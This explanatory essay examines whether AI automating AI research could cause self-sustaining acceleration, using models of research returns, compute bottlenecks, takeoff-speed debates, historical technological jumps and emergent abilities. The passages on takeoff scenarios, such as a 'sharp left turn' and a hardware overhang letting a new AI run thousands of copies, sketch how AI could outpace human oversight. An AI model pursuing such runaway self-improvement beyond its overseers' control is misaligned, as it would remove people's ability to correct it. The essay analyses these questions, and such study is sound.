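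*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more damaging objection, which is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have come from reinforcement learning rather than from coding agents. On Epoch AI's public index, the industry's speed-up in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, which was the first to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled.

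This fits several facts. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and during 2026 the best public scores on Epoch AI's index roughly followed the trend for reasoning models. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mention hiring, which one of them calls the biggest factor, and a third favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

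But the objection explains the start of the faster pace better than its continuation, and METR's 80% refers to the continuation. Public scores also leave out the unreleased models that METR relied on. Anthropic's pace should settle at the new rate if the company was only catching up on a method that OpenAI had used earlier, but it should keep rising if AI is doing more of the research with each new model. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which is happening.

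### Other evidence from inside the companies

OpenAI reported different measurements in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

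By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure includes time spent on failures, and many of the successes needed a person's help. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000, so OpenAI presumably finds the work useful.

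OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents. The company warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such figures.

Anthropic has tested how well its models run an experiment once somebody has set the goal. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while getting the same result. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models are far better than people at this narrow kind of work, but the 52-fold gain is in the speed of the code, not the speed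 of research as a whole.

AI could also ease the shortage of chips by choosing experiments better. If a model's choices let a company get twice as much from the same computing power across all its research, the speed-up from better choices alone would be about 1.4 times under Greenblatt's rule.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research, task by task. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and calculated that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027. Even on that trend, people were still in charge of the research in late 2026.

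### What people still do

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still decide which problems to work on and which results to trust. OpenAI's researchers set its priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was a minimal share, although every type had grown since January. Anthropic likewise says that Claude can usually find a method once someone gives it a goal, but is much worse at choosing the goal.

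An Anthropic project shows how much of the research process AI could handle on its own in the spring of 2026. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

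Other tests found weaker judgement. *METR*, a page from the same set of notes, describes how METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem before the model's release. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions.

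Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it depends on Claude fairly comparing Claude models' answers with people's.

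As agents take over more of the research, the work left to humans takes up a larger share of researchers' time, and OpenAI expects it to become an important bottleneck. If people kept a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would limit labour uplift to 10 rather than 2. By the arithmetic in the first table, even an uplift of 10 would only about double the pace of progress, unless companies also had more computing power for experiments or used it better.

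## Could AI-driven research keep accelerating by itself?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they could. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good was too confident that machines able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. Each better machine also faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may never come if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, or if research runs short of something else it needs, such as chips.

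People usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term means. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that keeps speeding up progress or for research done without people. Cunningham and colleagues ask more precisely whether AI would keep raising the pace of progress if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it might not happen even if AI did all of a company's research.

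### Better researchers against harder problems

In the simplest model, the answer depends on one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the A in effective compute, so doubling it halves the operations needed for the same result. Cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If both start at 1, then

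A = R^r,

where R is cumulative effort. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work from twice the workforce, and takes

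2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
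| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | about 55 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7.1 months | 12 months | 29 months | no limit |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, including those where progress accelerates. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, but the workforce doubles, so it takes less time. Economists have found that research effort keeps rising and its productivity keeps falling in industries from farming to semiconductors. That is a sound reason to doubt Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that r is below 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also makes the point that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work.

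No real process could follow the formula to infinity. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, hardly enough time for a serious experiment. Gains from better software are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. And some research steps have to wait for others, so twice as many researchers may not finish in half the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, who argues that this could delay a runaway even after AI has taken over the research.

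The loop doesn't have to run for long to matter, though. In two years, software efficiency would rise 32-fold at r = 1.2 and more than ninefold at r = 0.8, even though at 0.8 each doubling would take longer than the last.

### How large is r?

When software efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use that value. They take the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study and base the tripling of effort on the growth in staff and computing power at leading companies. But they also list several other estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and these give very different values of r for the same growth in effort.

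| Growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Pretraining at the scale of leading models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold a year | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold a year | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold a year | All stages of development | 2.1 |

These figures are consistent with anything from acceleration that soon fades to runaway acceleration in under two years. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because staff counts include people who do no research and companies have published almost nothing about how much of their research budget they spend on running AI.

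Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r from the history of particular kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, read the results as showing that r could be above 1, though the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If the first doubling took six months, the second would take 17 months with an r of 0.4, while with an r of 3.6 all the doublings would fit into about 15 months.

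More data of the same kind may not narrow the range much, because the method itself has problems. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that the estimates rely on average growth rates and often assume steady progress, so they don't cleanly capture a change such as the arrival of reasoning models. Forecasters then apply the result to a workforce many times larger than any in the data. Some of the measured improvement in software may also come from better data, which more researchers can't necessarily produce. And while researchers were improving the software, their employers were buying far more chips. If the extra chips caused much of the improvement, a loop with a fixed stock of chips will be weaker than the historical r suggests.

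### The compute bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill show how much this last problem matters. In their figures for leading companies, software efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. In logarithms, which make growth rates easy to combine, these are 1.1, 0.85 and 1.3. If researchers get all the credit, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and the loop accelerates. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grows at

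(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15,

and r is just under 1. With fixed chips, only the researchers multiply. Since they account for a third of the effort, the effective value of r falls to about 0.3. After a six-month doubling, the next would take more than two years.

That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Kwa used σ to compare code with other work. Here it measures how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is above 1, a large enough number of AI researchers can get round almost any shortage, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise. When thinking and computing power start out equally important, the ceiling is

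2^(σ/(1 − σ))

times the starting level. That is twice the starting level if σ is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.8, and 512 times if it is 0.9. A value slightly below 1 would therefore stop the loop eventually, but perhaps only after an enormous speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If computing power substitutes well for researchers, the companies should have bought a lot more of it per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make a software-only explosion plausible.

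But leading models also became much larger, so experiments on models of nearly that size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

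The data, only 27 observations with one per company per year, are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The exact ratio matters less than whether it stayed the same for a decade, which is unlikely in an industry that changed so much.

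Davidson replies to the bottleneck objection that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. He and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that experiments and training runs have become more efficient and could continue to do so. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind.

Better algorithms can sustain the acceleration only if experiments don't have to grow along with the best models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective size of the leading model by as much as they increase the effective computing power for experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. Smaller experiments help, but not enough if they stay the same fraction of the leading model's size. If researchers can always learn what they need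 from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size experiment, but that number doesn't grow with the next generation. To overcome this limit through small experiments, AI has to become steadily better at using them to predict what will work in large models.

That is part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn a lot from each experiment. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast based on this kind of reasoning, treats improving taste as the main possible cause of an explosion. In its simulations, the loop sometimes reaches superintelligence within months and sometimes slows until more chips arrive.

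Some evidence suggests that small experiments are a poor guide. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms paid off mainly in large models, which is why the table of growth rates has a lower figure for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in the software do nothing until the company trains on more chips. But they also offer a defence of the loop. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have every reason to look for a different kind.

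### How strong was the loop in 2026?

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with an estimate of how much a more capable model helps. With chips fixed, acceleration sustains itself if

r × u × s > 1.

Here s is the number of ECI points a company gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. They take r as 1 and estimate s at 6.5 from the relationship between models' training compute and their scores, so u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

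On these figures, doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, 4.5 points roughly double it. The next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so it takes about as long as the last. If each point raises research effort by more than that, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The actual effect seems to have been weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in the spring of 2026. Spread over those 16 points, that uplift is about 9% per point, compounded. If that rate continued with no growth in chips or staff, each doubling of software efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

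Even 9% is probably too high. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift gives 6%, and both figures cover only researchers' own work, which is one of the inputs to research.

The loop may still be above the threshold, because the 9% is an average and AI helped researchers much less at the start of the period than at the end. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is rising, and call their calculation very rough.

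They also suggest estimating u from what companies spend. Research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. The benefit to research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30%, and slightly more than its entire budget if it is 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

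More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The simple model includes this advantage but the main calculation leaves it out, and adding it could push the loop over the threshold. At present, however, extra AI researchers seem to stop finding improvements quickly. METR measured this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. AI agents found some improvements for much less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point at which they stalled means little.

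Assuming a fixed supply of chips is also a simplification. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better ones. A research loop too weak to sustain itself on fixed hardware could therefore still accelerate with this extra investment, but more slowly, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories. Whitfill and Cunningham don't consider the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

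Such an acceleration might also be narrow. Computers can often check whether an algorithm has improved, so AI could become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at management, medicine or law. In the model from Cunningham and colleagues, the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Other abilities benefit from the resulting software but don't help improve it, and a lack of suitable data could slow their progress. The loop could then run for years before it produced general intelligence.

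### Telling a single gain from a loop

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this can't show whether AI-driven research will keep accelerating by itself. A useful new tool that everybody adopts within a year could double the pace once without causing any further acceleration.

Even if AI did cause the change, a strong loop and a weak one would produce similar early data. Suppose AI takes over a company's research and cuts the time for software efficiency to double from twelve months to six. The next doubling takes 5.3 months with a strong loop (r = 1.2) and 7.1 months with a weak one (r = 0.8). Irregular release dates and noisy benchmark scores could easily hide a difference of under two months. The fifth doubling differs much more, taking 3.8 months with the strong loop and a year with the weak one. But the company needs two years to complete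 five doublings with the strong loop, and more than three and a half with the weak one.

Growth in chips makes the test harder still. Let software efficiency and the stock of chips grow at rates g_A and g_K. The amount of AI research then grows at g_A + g_K, and because r is the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in effort, the pace settles at

g_A = r × g_K / (1 − r)

when r is below 1. With r at 0.8, software efficiency would double four times for every doubling of the chips. That is extremely fast, and a company could accelerate for years on the way there. But the pace would then level off, and it would fall if the chips stopped multiplying. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, researchers have to subtract the growth in chips, staff and data from the growth in results.

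For AI-driven research to keep accelerating by itself, the improvement AI contributes has to keep increasing from one model to the next. *From Grind to Grasp* counts it as a gain when a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, but calls the process recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue across a whole sequence of systems. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) is stricter, requiring each generation to improve the next, without human input, by more than the previous generation improved it. If three successive models, given the same chips, improved training efficiency by 20%, 30% and 45%, that would be good evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Improvements of 45%, 20% and 8% would suggest that AI was running out of easy improvements.

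Continued acceleration also depends on which parts of the process are improving. Amdahl's law applies to the cost of training as well as to researchers' time. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts, making that part ten times cheaper makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement adds only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They think it is most likely in work that takes little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less likely in the design of new architectures, where a proper test may require a large training run. Rapid gains in easily checked work but few in architecture design would therefore suggest a growth spurt.

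An experiment could answer part of the question without waiting for several generations of models. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. If teams with many AI researchers and few chips kept up with better-equipped teams, the compute bottleneck would look much less serious. Such trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

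## How would a sudden jump to general intelligence differ from gradual progress?

A "fast takeoff" can mean that AI reaches general intelligence in a single leap, or only that it goes from human-level ability to far beyond it within months. The transition could be continuous, with each system only a little better than the last, and still finish before most people have reacted. A leap could also come in the middle of decades of slow improvement.

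### Defining a slow takeoff

According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies a takeoff as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins.

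World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows by about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and it would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same kind of test to history, looking for times when output doubled in some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

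Output is an awkward measure, though, because AI that improves steadily could still change output very suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 while AI output starts at 0.1 and grows eightfold every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
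|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100.8 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 106.4 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 151.2 | 42% |
| 4 | 409.6 | 509.6 | 237% |

AI output grows at a constant rate in this model, yet the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. It would be slow only if AI output grew less than about threefold a year, and the combined revenue of the leading AI companies has been growing faster than that. I wouldn't take the threshold literally, because growth would probably slow as AI took over more of the economy, and AI can't yet replace most workers. But the model does show that someone can expect smooth technical progress and still expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

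Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, distrusts the measure for another reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his response to Christiano's essay, he predicts that regulation and slow adoption will keep world output near its old trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues against defining takeoff by GDP. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. This avoids the problem of slow adoption, but it requires judging what AI could automate if people let it.

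Ability itself can also rise quickly without a jump. If a model can do a 40-hour task and the time horizon of new models doubles every 3.6 months, its successors will be able to do a 2,000-hour task, equal to a working year, about 20 months later. If AI-driven research tripled the pace, that would take under seven months. A company that released a model at every doubling would never make an unusually large step. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* makes the same point about human evolution, which was gradual but much too quick for other animals to adapt to.

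### Arguments for a jump

A sudden jump could happen if AI lacks a single essential idea, which researchers then find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a basic breakthrough that lets an AI understand and redesign more of its own algorithms. He later added that an AI built on 19 of 20 necessary insights won't have 95% of the final system's ability. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI but broke the trend in playing strength. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not just slower aeroplanes.

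A jump could also happen when existing skills become general enough to combine. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms rather than its size. If so, a fairly small change in the brain's design made humans capable in many new fields at once.

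Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, calls the AI version of this a "sharp left turn". He expects some AI eventually to generalise so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without having practised the hardest tasks in those fields. He adds that the AI wouldn't need to redesign itself to do this, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

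Feedback can produce a threshold too. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi tested in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced. As Fermi pulled out a control rod in small steps, the radiation rose and levelled off each time, because k was still below 1. After one more step k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. At the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not been delayed. A research loop like the one described in the previous section could also cross its threshold after an ordinary improvement.

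The last argument concerns computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as already having enough hardware to run many powerful AIs by the time somebody develops the software. The first such system could then be copied thousands of times almost immediately. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that training can create an overhang by itself, because the chips that trained a model can then run copies of it. Some people concluded that companies should build AI as quickly as possible, so that spare hardware never accumulates. The same page rejects this because an AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might find algorithms that let a thousand successors run on the same chips.

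### Worse versions and small gains

Christiano's main reply is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse general intelligence would be nearly as valuable, so somebody should build it first. In the essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss, he argues that if a company can raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world. He thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution never selected them for usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can.

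Yudkowsky answers that the worse version of a technology is often nearly worthless. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He accepts that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but he says the gap could be only a month or an hour.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject (Yudkowsky and Hanson), argues from the economy rather than the individual inventor. According to Yudkowsky's account of his view, which Hanson hadn't confirmed, no single AI will contribute more than a tiny share of total progress. Improvements come from many projects, and a developer usually earns more by selling a discovery than by keeping it to itself. Laggards catch up cheaply, as China did by importing technology. Although Hanson rejects a sudden jump, he still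 expects extremely fast growth, and has predicted a world economy that doubles every month to every year.

The record since 2021 favours Christiano and Hanson. Chatbots earned money before agents worked, agents could do an hour's work before they could do a week's, and several companies reached each level within months of one another. None of this rules out a threshold further on, and it is hard to say what would, because Soares doesn't expect much new evidence before the turn and admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. Mathematics may be the nearest thing to a test so far. AI went from school contests to famous open problems in about two years, while its general scores stayed close to trend. But developers deliberately train models to do mathematics, so Soares could reasonably say that it isn't the kind of generalisation he means.

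The hardware argument for a sudden jump has changed most. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, objected that any hardware overhang had probably been used up already and could only help once. Rents for AI chips rose in early 2026, so there is little sign of idle capacity. But a company that found a much better algorithm could still switch its existing data centres, which are now enormous, to the new model.

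### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts tried to replace such analogies with a count. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The size of a jump is the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once:

size in years = (new value − value the trend predicted) / yearly progress on the trend.

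For an exponential trend, the values are logarithms. Jumps of more than 100 years of progress count as large, and a jump is "robust" if it clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Ten events passed both tests. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to more than 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Other cases were much less important. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer thought a giant ship was a good idea. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

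The measured size of a jump depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an ordinary trend, but ship sizes had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Several jumps happened when a slower process reached a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes, rather than the Atlantic record, could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same observation about intercontinental missiles. AI's ability to replace people in a job may jump in the same way, because even a quickly improving agent doesn't replace anyone until it makes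 few enough mistakes to work unsupervised.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. This can only be an upper limit for technology in general, because the team chose trends that people had suggested were discontinuous. Such jumps occurred on average once per trend every thousand years. But 1.4% of new data points were large jumps, so a technology that sets ten records a year would have about a 13% chance of one each year. That is more than a hundred times the first rate, and I don't see a good argument for preferring either rate for AI. The study found no substantial jump in its two AI trends. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved so smoothly that one result four years ahead of trend stood out.

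Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes it almost impossible for current AI to qualify. If time horizons double every 131 days, a ten-year jump is 28 doublings, so a model expected to manage 16-hour tasks would have to manage tasks that take about two million working years. It makes more sense to count in months for AI, since a model even one year ahead of trend would be startling.

Grace also found that in 14 of 15 cases where a trend's growth rate changed sharply, a jump came with it. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, although she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

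### Did language models' abilities emerge suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported what looked like sudden jumps in AI abilities. On some tasks, small models did no better than chance, but models above a certain size did well. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, general intelligence might appear that way too.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the leaps came from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they found that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match produced sharp jumps while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model must get every one right. If its average loss is L per token, and every token is equally hard, then

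chance per token = e^(−L), and chance for the whole answer = e^(−nL).

Here is what happens to a ten-token answer if the loss halves with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Training compute | Loss per token | Each token right | Wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
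| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the values in the last column stay near zero and then rise sharply. The smallest model gets one answer in 3,000 right, so it would probably get none right on a test with a few hundred questions. The other part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case was that small models that seem to have no ability turn out to have some when tested on enough questions.

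The explanation clearly works for some tasks, but later research suggests it doesn't cover all of them. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the leaps remained. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese benchmark C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability a model gave to the correct answer and its Brier score,

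(1/N) × Σ (y − ŷ)²,

where ŷ is the probability the model gives to an option, y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over every option of all N questions. Neither measure has a cut-off. Even so, all three began to improve only once the model's loss in pretraining had fallen below a certain level.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the statistics used by Schaeffer and colleagues. Their score divides a model family's total gain by its typical gain from one model size to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the typical gain is 10, so the score is 8.5. That is below their threshold for emergence, even though the last step is an obvious leap of 70 points.

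In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed between runs. The results fell into two separate clusters, even when measured with a continuous error score. If larger models are just more likely to end up in the better cluster, a chart with one training run per size can show a sudden jump even though the odds of a good result were improving gradually.

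Some of the leaps are real on any reasonable measure, but each was limited to a narrow set of abilities. The scoring argument is also less reassuring than it seems, because some tasks really are all-or-nothing, such as writing a proof or a program that must run. A model that goes from 2% to 61% on such a task has become useful quite suddenly, regardless of how its loss changed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about which measure corresponds to mastering the task. A smooth decline in loss would give good warning only if researchers knew in advance what level of loss a dangerous ability required, and so far they have mostly found such levels afterwards.

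### Two candidates from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive reasoning test in which players get no instructions and have to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

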